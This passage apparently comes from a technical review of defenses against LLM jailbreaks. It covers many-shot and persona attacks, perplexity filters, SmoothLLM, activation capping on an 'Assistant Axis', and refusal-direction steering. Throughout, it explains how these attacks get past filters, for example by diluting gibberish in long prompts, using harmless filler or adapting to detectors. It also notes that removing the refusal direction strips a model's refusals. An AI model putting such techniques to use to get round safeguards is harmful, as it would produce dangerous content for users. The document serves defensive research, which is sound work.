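The expression inside the exponential is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token. If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of strings from GCG, the gradient-based attack, had a perplexity above 1,000. The dialogues in a many-shot prompt are ordinary prose, so the filter has nothing to detect. A long prompt can also hide gibberish by diluting it in the average. For example, 20 nonsense tokens with an average NLL of 10 have a perplexity of about 22,000 by themselves, but in a prompt of 10,000 tokens whose other tokens average 2, they raise the overall perplexity only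 from 7.4 to 7.5. A defender can avoid this dilution by scoring the prompt in short windows, but many-shot dialogues pass that check too.

Re-tokenization splits text into smaller pieces than the model normally sees. Machine-generated attack strings depend on an exact sequence of tokens, so a different split can ruin them. The method has little effect on ordinary prose because a capable model can usually still read words that have been broken up.

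SmoothLLM makes its random character edits in N copies of the prompt, generates a reply to each copy, and lets a majority vote decide. It works well on GCG, whose success falls below 1% when the edits affect 10% of the characters. The vote can amplify a weak protection, but only if the edits break the attack in at least about half of the copies. Let α be the probability that the edits break the attack in one copy. The defense then holds with probability

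Σ (N choose t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, the defense holds more than 99% of the time if α = 0.8, but only about 15% of the time if α = 0.3, which is worse than the 30% for a single edited copy. Changing a few characters leaves the meaning of hundreds of dialogues intact, so α is probably low for a many-shot attack. Running N copies of a 70,000-token prompt also takes a lot of compute.

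In paraphrasing, a second model rewords the prompt. Semantic Smoothing, a variant of SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt by paraphrasing, summarizing, translating or reformatting it, then takes a vote over the model's responses to them. In theory, summarizing is the most promising of these against many-shot attacks, because a summary of 200 dialogues no longer contains 200 examples to imitate. But summarizing a contract or codebase would also remove the details, which are usually why the customer sent a long prompt.

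Pratap and colleagues tested six input-side defenses on six open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources. The prompts used ordinary language, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. None were many-shot prompts, but in both kinds the harm lies in the meaning of the text. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 records, and random character edits raised attack success in some cases. The researchers concluded that, for a given type of attack, safety depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of defense.

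### A test on Llama 3.1

In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) tested several of these defenses against plain many-shot prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They made three attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if the classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled any attempt a success. They tested two versions of In-Context Defense, one with the original paper's wording and one with questions from their own collection.

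| Defense | Attack success, 8 shots | Attack success, 128 shots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 42% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 42% |
| SmoothLLM | 0% | 42% |
| Reminder in the system prompt | 0% | 44% |
| In-Context Defense, original wording | 2% | 46% |
| In-Context Defense, researchers' own questions | 10% | 48% |
| Re-tokenization | 6% | 52% |

At 128 shots, no defense lowered attack success. The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM left it unchanged, and the system-prompt reminder, both versions of In-Context Defense and re-tokenization raised it. But each request accounts for two percentage points, so the reminder's increase is a single request, and even the largest increase, from 21 successful requests to 26, could be chance. The table is therefore weak evidence that these defenses backfire. Any of them could also have a modest benefit that the table doesn't show, but an effect as large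 as the one Anthropic reported for its warnings would have been obvious.

The 8-shot column is a poor measure of protection, because the undefended model complied with only one request in 50. The apparent successes of SmoothLLM and the reminder reflect a change on only that one request. Ma and colleagues wrote that re-tokenization also weakened the attack at 8 shots, but in their results compliance rose from one request to three.

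The measured effect of re-tokenization depends heavily on the scoring method. When Ma and colleagues instead counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, the attack success rate was 100% at every length. They noticed that the model's output began to copy the defense's alterations. If the model splits words the same way, a search for a phrase like "I cannot" will miss its refusals.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the defenses did slightly better than in those of Ma and colleagues, but the attack still worked more than half the time. A perplexity filter lowered the success of 32-shot attacks on Llama from 63.5% to 56.5%, and In-Context Defense with ten refusals lowered it to 55.0%. Three groups have now tried placing refusal examples at the start, on different models, and found a small gain or none, so the evidence against this defense is fairly strong.

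### Long prompts with nothing harmful in the examples

A developer could instead train a classifier to look for the harmful dialogues themselves. A serious obstacle is that the examples may not need to be harmful, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with material that included harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, ordinary prose, meaningless placeholder text, and a single question-and-answer pair repeated many times. Each prompt ended with one of 50 clearly harmful requests. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, repeating each test five times in shuffled order, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

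Harmless dialogues worked about as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they worked better. On those models, placeholder text and repetitions of one harmless pair also matched or beat the harmful dialogues. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. Attack success typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model is simply copying harmful behavior. A model could learn from harmless dialogues that it should always answer, since they show an assistant answering every question, but placeholder prose contains no such pattern. Kim and colleagues suspect a general weakness in how models handle long inputs, but acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism.

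Safety training may also have shifted the weakness from harmful examples toward harmless ones. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B from before chat training, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as Anthropic's explanation predicts. In the chat version, harmful examples were less effective than before, and harmless ones were more effective. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, but training a model to resist long runs of harmful dialogue does not necessarily make it resist long runs of harmless text such as recipes.

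A filter that searches for harmful examples would let most of these prompts through. A perplexity filter might catch some of the placeholder text but not the prose, and it would be unlikely to flag repeated dialogue, which is highly predictable. Flagging prompts for length would catch them all, but it would also flag legitimate long inputs such as uploaded books. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers need protection beyond input filters.

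Even when the filler in a long prompt is harmless, the harmful request still comes at the end, so a classifier could read the last message separately. Attackers would then have to disguise the request, which would make their task harder. A warning at the end of the prompt also does not depend on what the earlier text contains, so it might work as well against harmless filler as it did against harmful dialogues, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Anthropic tested this.

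The main experiments also included an instruction that gave the model a secret role. When a harmless instruction replaced it, the attacks mostly failed, and their success rate rose mainly near the maximum length. At most prompt lengths, filler therefore seems to work only when combined with a persona, so defenders can also look for persona instructions. The results come from open models, and the researchers excluded most commercial ones because built-in safety filters would have obscured the model's own behavior.

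### Attackers who know about the defense

None of these tests used an attacker who had studied the defense. Chen and colleagues included Crescendo and X-Teaming, but no attacks designed around the appended refusal example. Pratap and colleagues deliberately used public prompts, which were enough to show that some defenses fail. The warnings and the appended refusal, which did well in other tests, still need to be tested against attacks designed to defeat them.

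*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defense that rewrites prompts according to a rule before the model receives them. Its threat model distinguishes attackers who do not know that a defense exists, attackers who know it exists but not which rule it uses, and attackers who know the rule and can optimize against it. The experiments used fixed attacks, so they measure the defense's effect only against attackers unaware of it, and the researchers claim no robustness against someone who knows the rule.

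An appended warning is only a sentence or two of text, which an attacker can learn. Anthropic printed its warnings in full in the paper's appendix, so an attacker facing the same wording could try many prompts against it and keep whichever worked. A company can rewrite a warning in minutes, much faster than it could retrain a model, and could also vary the wording from one prompt to the next. A more forceful warning would probably raise over-refusal, however. On open models, the person running the model controls the prompt and can leave the warning out.

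## Keeping a model's activations close to its default assistant persona

If a persona jailbreak's effect shows up in a model's activations, a developer could reverse it while the model is running, without recognizing the prompt that caused it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of three open models that tracks how close each model is to its usual assistant character. When they limited how far two of the models could move away from that character along this direction, harmful replies to persona attacks fell by nearly 60%. Roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks still worked, and the researchers did not test attackers who knew about the defense.

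### How the researchers found the direction

A model's activations are its internal state, a list of several thousand numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between the averages of two sets of points as a direction in that space.

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write a list of 275 roles, including editor, consultant, ghost and leviathan, and five system prompts for each role. They combined each prompt with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 replies per role. GPT-4.1 mini sorted the replies by whether the tested model had played the role fully, partly or not at all. They averaged the tested model's activations separately over the full and partial role-playing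 replies, giving up to two vectors per role. They also averaged its activations over replies to the same questions with no system prompt, or with a neutral one that told it to respond as itself.

The Assistant Axis is the average vector for these default replies minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. Lu and colleagues computed one axis for each layer. They used no jailbreak prompts to do so, which means they did not fit the axis to the attacks they later tested it on.

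Subtracting one average from another gives a direction even when that direction is meaningless, so Lu and colleagues checked the Assistant Axis with a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most. They ran it on the role vectors of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters like tricksters, bohemians and ghosts to ones like reviewers, analysts and consultants, and the default assistant was almost at the end of this range. The main direction was also similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

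The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations at every token. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba lab that developed it. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

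Much of the direction seems to form before safety training. When Lu and colleagues applied it to versions of Gemma and Llama without chat training, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose. The assistant end therefore seems to represent a helpful professional, who is usually harmless, but it does not directly measure whether a reply is safe.

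### The persona attacks

The attacks come from a dataset that Shah and colleagues published in 2023, which covers 44 categories of harm, including hate speech, disinformation and academic cheating. For each category, it has several characters likely to cooperate, system prompts that set up those characters, and questions to ask them. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of prompts and questions. The three models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions without the characters.

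The difference overstates how much refusal the characters removed, because some of the questions are harmless without the characters and give a model no reason to refuse. One asks how alternative news sources can gain followers and credibility, which becomes a request for help with disinformation only when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist. Another asks how to reduce overhead costs, which becomes a request for help with tax evasion only when the model is playing a tax evader. The high rates under attack are still striking, since Meta and Alibaba released these versions of Llama and Qwen more than a year after the dataset came out.

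DeepSeek-V3 judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a human's in 91.6% of 200 sampled cases, which is accurate enough to detect a large drop in harmful replies. But the agreement rate doesn't measure whether the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on steered and unsteered replies. This matters because the steered models tended to give milder answers rather than refuse, and some of these answers were ambiguous. When Gemma played an activist who encourages self-harm as a protest, its steered reply recommended peaceful protest and crisis support but also said that drastic measures are sometimes necessary.

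### How activation capping works

Steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful replies in all three models. But steering changes the activations at every token, whether or not the model is behaving normally, and Anthropic's summary of the research warns that this could damage the model's other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when it is too far from the assistant end:

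h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, and v is the Assistant Axis at that layer. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends toward the assistant end, and τ is the lowest projection that the defense allows. The formula raises a lower projection exactly to τ only if v has a length of one, so the developer has to scale v to that length first.

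If the floor is 5 and a token's projection is 2, min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, min(8 − 5, 0) is 0, and h doesn't change. Capping leaves every part of h that is perpendicular to v unchanged, which is probably why the model can still follow the subject of the conversation. It adds very little computation, because each capped layer needs only one dot product per token and sometimes a vector addition.

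Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped several adjacent ones. Capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80 worked best. Lu and colleagues did not report capping Gemma.

To choose the floor, they measured the projections of 912,000 replies, most of them from models playing a character or displaying a trait. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capabilities. They also report that the average assistant reply is at about the same level, which is puzzling because the assistant should be near the top of the distribution. They may have counted percentiles down from the assistant end, which would put the floor above about three-quarters of the replies instead of one-quarter.

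The floor is close to the average assistant reply, so many ordinary replies must fall at least slightly below it. Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behavior untouched. Capping probably adjusts the activations in a large share of ordinary conversations, though its effect on what the model writes in them may well be small.

### How many attacks still work

The nearly 60% reduction is relative to each model's own starting rate. Anthropic's summary gives a lower figure of roughly 50%, without explaining the difference. Qwen and Llama both started somewhere between 65.3% and 88.5%, so the share of attacks that still work lies between the two columns of this table:

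| Source of the figure | Reduction | Remaining, from 65.3% | Remaining, from 88.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 60% | 26.1% | 35.4% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 32.7% | 44.3% |

Even by the more favorable figure, about 290 to 390 of the 1,100 attacks still produced a harmful reply from each capped model. Attackers can also try again, so capping alone would not stop a persistent attacker. It could be useful alongside other defenses, because it needs no list of known attacks and takes almost no extra compute.

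To test whether capping activations made the model less capable, Lu and colleagues ran four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for general knowledge (1,400), GSM8K for mathematics (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping would weaken the model's softer skills. Performance did not fall, and it improved slightly under some settings.

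### Persona drift and harm in the next turn

Lu and colleagues also found that ordinary conversations can move a model away from the assistant end, a shift they call persona drift. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with three other models playing the users. The tested models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

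The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. Across about 15,000 user messages per model, the meaning of a message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. An attacker may therefore not need a long conversation to move the model, and a defender can measure the position again at each turn without keeping a record of earlier ones.

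To test whether drift leads to harm, the researchers built two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions from the jailbreak dataset. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. When the first reply was near the assistant end, the second was very rarely harmful.

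With a correlation of this size, position on the axis accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Which character the model adopts also matters a great deal. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect a model's willingness to cooperate, similarly concludes that movement along the axis does not capture which other character the model has taken on.

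A direction that represents a harmful character might therefore be a better target than the Assistant Axis. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In a model fine-tuned to be evil, successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated a direction for evil character, while failed direct harmful requests hardly did. But because the jailbreaks succeeded and the direct requests failed, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the persona from the effect of complying.

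Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations with capping turned on. In one, the user began by telling Qwen to play an information broker who helps clients with insider trading. Without capping, the projection dropped and Qwen answered a series of unethical questions. The projection fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these explanations, the projection returned to its normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request, about obtaining a fake passport, in half of the samples. With capping, the projection never dropped. Qwen still accepted the role but suggested ethical alternatives or refused.

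The replay reused the user's messages unchanged, although the user had written them in response to the uncapped model. It shows that capping changes the model's replies to a fixed script, but it is weaker evidence about how a live conversation would go, because a real attacker who was refused would probably rephrase the question or change the character.

### Settings chosen on the test data

Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using the same 1,100 attacks and four benchmarks that produced their main result. They tried four floors and three widths at each of several positions in the network. Choosing the best of many settings on the test data usually makes a result look better than it would on new data, and they report no held-out attacks. They also checked the chosen settings on the replayed conversations, but there were few of these, and they judged them by reading.

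This bias probably has little effect on the measured reduction in harm. The researchers tuned only a few settings, and with 1,100 attacks, chance typically moves a rate of 30% by about 1.4 percentage points. Even a bias several times that size would leave a large reduction. The bigger uncertainty is whether the settings work on other kinds of persona attack, since all 1,100 attacks came from one dataset and used the same format, a character in the system prompt.

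The finding that capping does not lower benchmark scores is less certain. The researchers summed the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. EQ-Bench's score is also noisy because it has only 171 problems. In a related experiment, switching to a faster software library lowered the models' scores by 2% to 3% on its own, which is as large as many drops that a developer would care about. A fairer summary would be that capping has no large effect on these four tests.

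### What capping does to role-play that users want

None of the benchmarks measures role-play, the ability that capping is most likely to damage. Capping treats all characters far from the assistant the same way, including the many harmless ones. In Qwen, the five roles least similar to the assistant included a pirate, a poet and a comedian. A user who asked a capped model to play a realistic pirate might get a milder character, or the usual assistant voice with a few nautical references.

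Writers could have the same problem, because requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end, along with emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner experience. A request to make a story rougher and more ironic could therefore trigger the defense. Anthropic reports that steering toward the assistant made the models resist prompts about role-playing, and capping pushes activations in the same direction. But capped Qwen kept playing the information broker, which suggests that a character can partly survive capping.

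Commercial models already drift out of some assigned characters. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave sarcastic and cold personas to models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. Over a conversation, the sarcastic ones became less hostile and the cold ones became warmer, moving toward each model's default behavior. Capping would probably strengthen this tendency, which would help against criminal personas but interfere with characters that a company designed for its product. The company could turn capping off for a storytelling app, but an attacker would find it easiest to set up a persona there. A different approach amplifies refusal during role-play without changing the character.

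### Later tests, other languages and attackers who adapt

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) independently reproduced the axis and obtained a similar reduction by steering. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, they recomputed the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as between two of their own runs. They then tested steering on a well-known persona jailbreak, in which the model plays an amoral chatbot, with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages other than English. Steering toward the assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful replies from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%.

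That is a reduction of about 55%. The attack, judge and set of languages all differed from the original study's, so the original result is fairly unlikely to be a product of one dataset. But Yoo and colleagues steered at a constant strength instead of capping, so the claim that capping preserves the model's abilities still rests on the original tests.

Their other results suggest that a floor set in English would work badly in other languages. They computed the axis in 31 languages, and its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. When they projected the model's normal replies onto the English axis, the average for each of the 30 other languages was below the English floor. Capping would therefore alter harmless conversations in all of these languages, and most in those with little text on the web. A developer could set a floor for each language,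 but the axis is also less reliable where the model plays roles badly. The judge counted 38% of Qwen's role-play replies as fully in character in the languages with the least web text, compared with 82% in those with the most.

The original finding that coding conversations are stable may not extend to long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in programming sessions where the model works as an agent over many steps, and found substantial drift in some. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed. Summarizing the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reset the drift, but adding a single message reminding the model of its role largely did. Such a reminder is much simpler than capping and works on models whose activations the developer cannot access. The study measured the models' tone and identity,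 though, so it does not show that a reminder would stop a jailbreak.

None of these studies tested capping against an adaptive attacker. The conference version of *The Assistant Axis* says in its abstract that the method stabilizes models against "adversarial persona-based jailbreaks", but its main test used a fixed set of attacks from 2023, long before the defense existed. Capping constrains one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so an attacker could look for prompts that produce harmful replies while the projection stays above the floor. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful replies, which is some reason for optimism, but they were answering plain harmful questions. Nobody knows whether this would hold for a gradual multi-turn attack that never assigns a character.

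The closest evidence comes from *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), which trains a different steering defense to adjust the model's activations strongly when they resemble those of a jailbroken model and hardly at all otherwise. Attack success was 7.10% when the attacker did not adapt. It rose to 12.55% when the researchers ran the gradient-based GCG attack against the defended model, and to 15.54% when they also designed the attack around the steering. The defense held up reasonably well, although the success rate more than doubled. Attacks on capping already succeed much more often than 7.10% without adapting to it.

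Anyone who runs an open model can leave out capping, just as they can leave out an added warning. Lu and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models or models trained to reason at length before answering, and they switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. They describe running the method in a real product as an open challenge.

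## Strengthening refusal while a model plays a role

Activation capping makes persona attacks less harmful by pulling the model back toward its usual assistant character, but a company that sells role-play would rather keep the character and strengthen only the refusals. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this on several open models, and the results varied widely. On Mistral-7B, strengthening refusal raised the success rate of a role-play attack from 63.5% to 78.0%. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, it lowered the rate from 81.5% to 38.0%, and also suppressing the persona lowered it to 17.5%.

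### Finding the refusal direction

Researchers find a refusal direction with the same kind of subtraction that produced the Assistant Axis, but they compare harmful prompts with harmless ones and scale the result to a length of one:

û = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction of this kind governs refusal in transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether the same holds for models with other designs. Falcon-Mamba, for example, keeps a running memory of the text instead of using attention, the mechanism that lets each token in a transformer draw on earlier ones.

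The direction is useful for a defense only if it controls refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Removing it while Falcon-Mamba processed plain harmful requests raised attack success from 10.5% to 41.5%, whereas attack success was 9.0% after a random direction was removed. The direction therefore controls refusal, so anyone with the weights can also use it to remove refusals.

The effect also depends on where researchers measure the direction. Each layer computes an output and adds it to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Directions measured in a layer's own output strengthened refusal, while those measured in the residual stream mostly reduced the model's text to repetition before it refused anything.

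The defense combines a detector with a push. The detector is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations once per prompt. If it rates the prompt harmful, the system adds the refusal direction to the output y of the chosen layers at every token of the reply, with strength α:

y ← y + α · û

The defense pushes the model toward refusal only when the detector flags a prompt. The researchers calibrated the strength of the push, α, separately for each model, since too strong a push makes the text incoherent. When they pushed on every prompt, Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the detector, it refused 12%, the same as with no defense.

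### Why a stronger push toward refusal can backfire

On Falcon-Mamba, the defense was much less effective against role-play than against other attacks. With 200 harmful requests per attack, the attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 30.0% for role-play, from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framing, and from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that dictate how the reply must begin.

The role-play replies explain the gap. With the defense on, 169 of the 200 opened with a disclaimer, up from 13 without it. But some then switched to giving the harmful answer, 28 of them explicitly. The push changed how the replies began, but the persona stayed in the prompt and influenced every later token. A stronger push did not help, because the text degenerated first.

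Bosco and Srinivasan think the same thing happened on Mistral to a greater degree, because the steering there was stronger and less well calibrated. The increase in persona attack success from 63.5% to 78.0% is 29 extra successes in 200 attempts, too many to attribute to chance. Their explanation is plausible, but the disclaimer counts come from Falcon-Mamba, not Mistral. The same setting on Mistral also cut the dictated-opening attack's success rate from 98.0% to 14.0%, so the steering was not simply too strong to work. It seems that refusal steering can make persona attacks more successful, and that nobody has established why it did so on Mistral.

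Some judges also misclassify replies of this kind. In a related test, researchers removed the refusal direction from RWKV-6, a recurrent model. The attack success rate was 28.3% when they checked for refusal phrases in the first 200 characters of each reply, and 54.7% when Llama Guard scored the whole reply. The phrase check will therefore overstate the effect of any defense that mainly changes a reply's opening.

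### Suppressing the persona as well

The researchers then measured a persona direction, the shift in activations that the role-play prompt adds to a harmful request. In Falcon-Mamba its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.30, so the two directions are different, and more of one does not cancel the other. They tested each intervention separately and then both together. The table gives attack success rates, with a dash for combinations they did not report.

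| Model and attack | No steering | Refusal strengthened | Persona suppressed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B, role-play, one layer | 81.5% | 38.0% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B, role-play, eight layers | 63.5% | 78.0% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B, role-play, one layer | 86.0% | – | – | 51.0% |
| Mistral-7B, stronger persona attack | 97.0% | 77.0% | 96.0% | 5.0% |
| RWKV-6, role-play | 19.0% | 8.0% | 77.5% | 57.0% |
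| Zamba2-7B, role-play | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The drop to 17.5% comes from a different model with a different architecture, so it does not show that the Mistral backfire was fixed. On Mistral, the combined method left about half of the ordinary role-play attacks working. It nearly eliminated a stronger persona attack, but that result comes from a single run. The two ordinary role-play tests on Mistral had different attack success rates without the defense (63.5% and 86.0%), so their results are not directly comparable.

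Suppressing the persona alone had almost no effect on Falcon-Mamba or Mistral, because dropping the character does not strengthen the model's refusal.

On Mistral, the combined method worked only when the researchers measured the persona and refusal directions in the output of the attention layers. There, the directions had a cosine similarity of −0.02 for the stronger persona attack, so removing the persona direction left the push toward refusal intact. In the residual stream, the similarity was 0.76, so removing the persona direction left only about 42% (1 − 0.76²) of the push toward refusal. The attack succeeded every time in that test.

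The method failed on the two remaining models in different ways. On RWKV-6, the detector flagged all of the harmful requests when they were plain but none when they were inside a well-known public role-play prompt, so the defense never switched on for the role-play requests. When the researchers applied the steering anyway, suppressing the persona quadrupled the attack's success. On Zamba2, a hybrid of the two designs, the attack had not worked without the defense but occasionally worked with it. The paper's summary of these failures also contradicts its own results on Falcon-Mamba by stating that refusal steering barely helped and persona suppression backfired. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the persona fix has to be calibrated for each model.

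### What the detector contributes

Bosco and Srinivasan built a simpler version of the defense that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. It matched the steering on both attack success and over-refusal. The simpler version should do better against role-play, because on Mistral the detector fired on every harmful prompt in the role-play test. A fixed refusal would have stopped all of those attacks, while steering let 78% through. The researchers present the steering as evidence about how refusal works inside models and do not recommend it as a product.

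Either version leaves role-play unchanged until the detector fires, so how much this disrupts role-play depends on how often the detector mistakes a harmless character for an attack. That rate depends heavily on the training data. A detector trained only on plain prompts fired on 100% of harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak template, on both transformers and on Zamba2, because it had learned to recognize the template. Adding harmless requests in the same templates to the training data fixed this on every model except Zamba2, where the problem remained at one of the two places where the detector can read activations.

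The reported over-refusal figures are probably too favorable, because the harmless test requests came from the same kind of data that the detector had learned not to flag. On OR-Bench's hard set, which the detector had not seen, it wrongly flagged 21% of harmless requests, and refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. None of these tests measured whether the model still played its characters well.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested attackers who adapted to the detector. On Falcon-Mamba, they optimized a string of text to evade the detector, but it still fired on all 100 prompts, and attack success was 1.0%. On a transformer, a similar attack on the whole system raised success from 3.7% to 15.3%. These attackers added strings or diluted the prompt with harmless sentences but did not write new personas, so the two-direction method has passed only tests in which the persona attacks it was meant for did not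 adapt to it. The failure on RWKV-6 suggests that a new persona could be a serious problem, since the prompt that evaded the detector was an old one that nobody had designed against it.

### Whether role-play hides the harm or blocks the refusal

A model playing a role might comply with a harmful request because the role-play stops it from detecting the harm, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. Which of these happens affects where a defense should act. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports experiments designed to distinguish the two.

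Researchers took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, on the same topic and in the same grammatical form. They put both versions in four role-play prompts set in respectable professional contexts, such as academic or historical analysis. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without the role-play, depending on the model and collection, and between 0% and 10.4% with it.

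The researchers subtracted the average activations for the harmless versions from those for the harmful ones, which gives a rough measure of how strongly the model distinguishes them. They did this at two positions, the request itself and the few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply. If r is the difference without role-play and δ is the difference with it, the score is

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

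A score of 1 means the distinction is as strong as it was without role-play, and 0 means it has vanished along that direction. The table gives scores for the late layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

| Requests | At the request | At the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, role-play removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, model still refused | – | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, role-play removed the refusal | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
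| HarmBench, model still refused | – | 0.35–0.40 |

Most of the distinction is still present at the request, even when the model goes on to comply, but little of it remains at the start of the reply. The evidence therefore favors the second possibility, that the model detects the harm but the role-play weakens the link between detecting harm and refusing. The score also drops a great deal when the model refuses, so a weak signal at the start of the reply makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

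The plain requests to Llama and Qwen included a short system message and the role-play versions did not, so removing it could explain some of the change. However, Gemma showed the same pattern, and its two conditions matched because it does not accept system messages. RWKV-6 is a possible counterexample because the detector failed completely on it, which suggests that in some models role-play can also hide the harm itself, at least from a classifier.

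To test whether the weakened signal causes the compliance, the researchers added the missing difference back to the activations at the start of the reply, without changing the prompt. At the best settings, the models again refused every request. When the researchers removed the signal from plain harmful requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. The researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests, so these figures show little more than what is possible.

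A later experiment used separate requests for choosing the settings and for the final test, though most of the test requests had appeared in the group's earlier analyses. It also split the role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and the instructions after the request. On three of the models, harmful compliance was 13.9% for plain requests, 17.7% with a persona alone, 65.8% with the scenario and instructions but no persona, and 80.2% with the complete prompt. A defense that looks only for an assigned character would therefore miss much of what makes these prompts work.

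The researchers then shifted the activations at the start of the reply toward the average activations for prompts without the scenario. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful compliance.

| Model | Prompts without a persona | Prompts with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | −14.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | −68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.4 |

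The edit worked on all four models when the prompt had no persona, but with a persona it lost most of its effect on every model except Gemma. It also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 87.4 points on Gemma and 33.5 points on Llama. The edit makes the model more likely to refuse in general, much like applying the push to every prompt, which made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86% of harmless requests.

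In one role-play setting, the edit raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests from 1.6% to 100%. It also raised the share of useful replies from 9.3% to 43.4%, because a refusal can still offer a safe alternative. Before the edit, 81.8% of replies were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The refusal rate alone therefore makes the edit look worse than it was.

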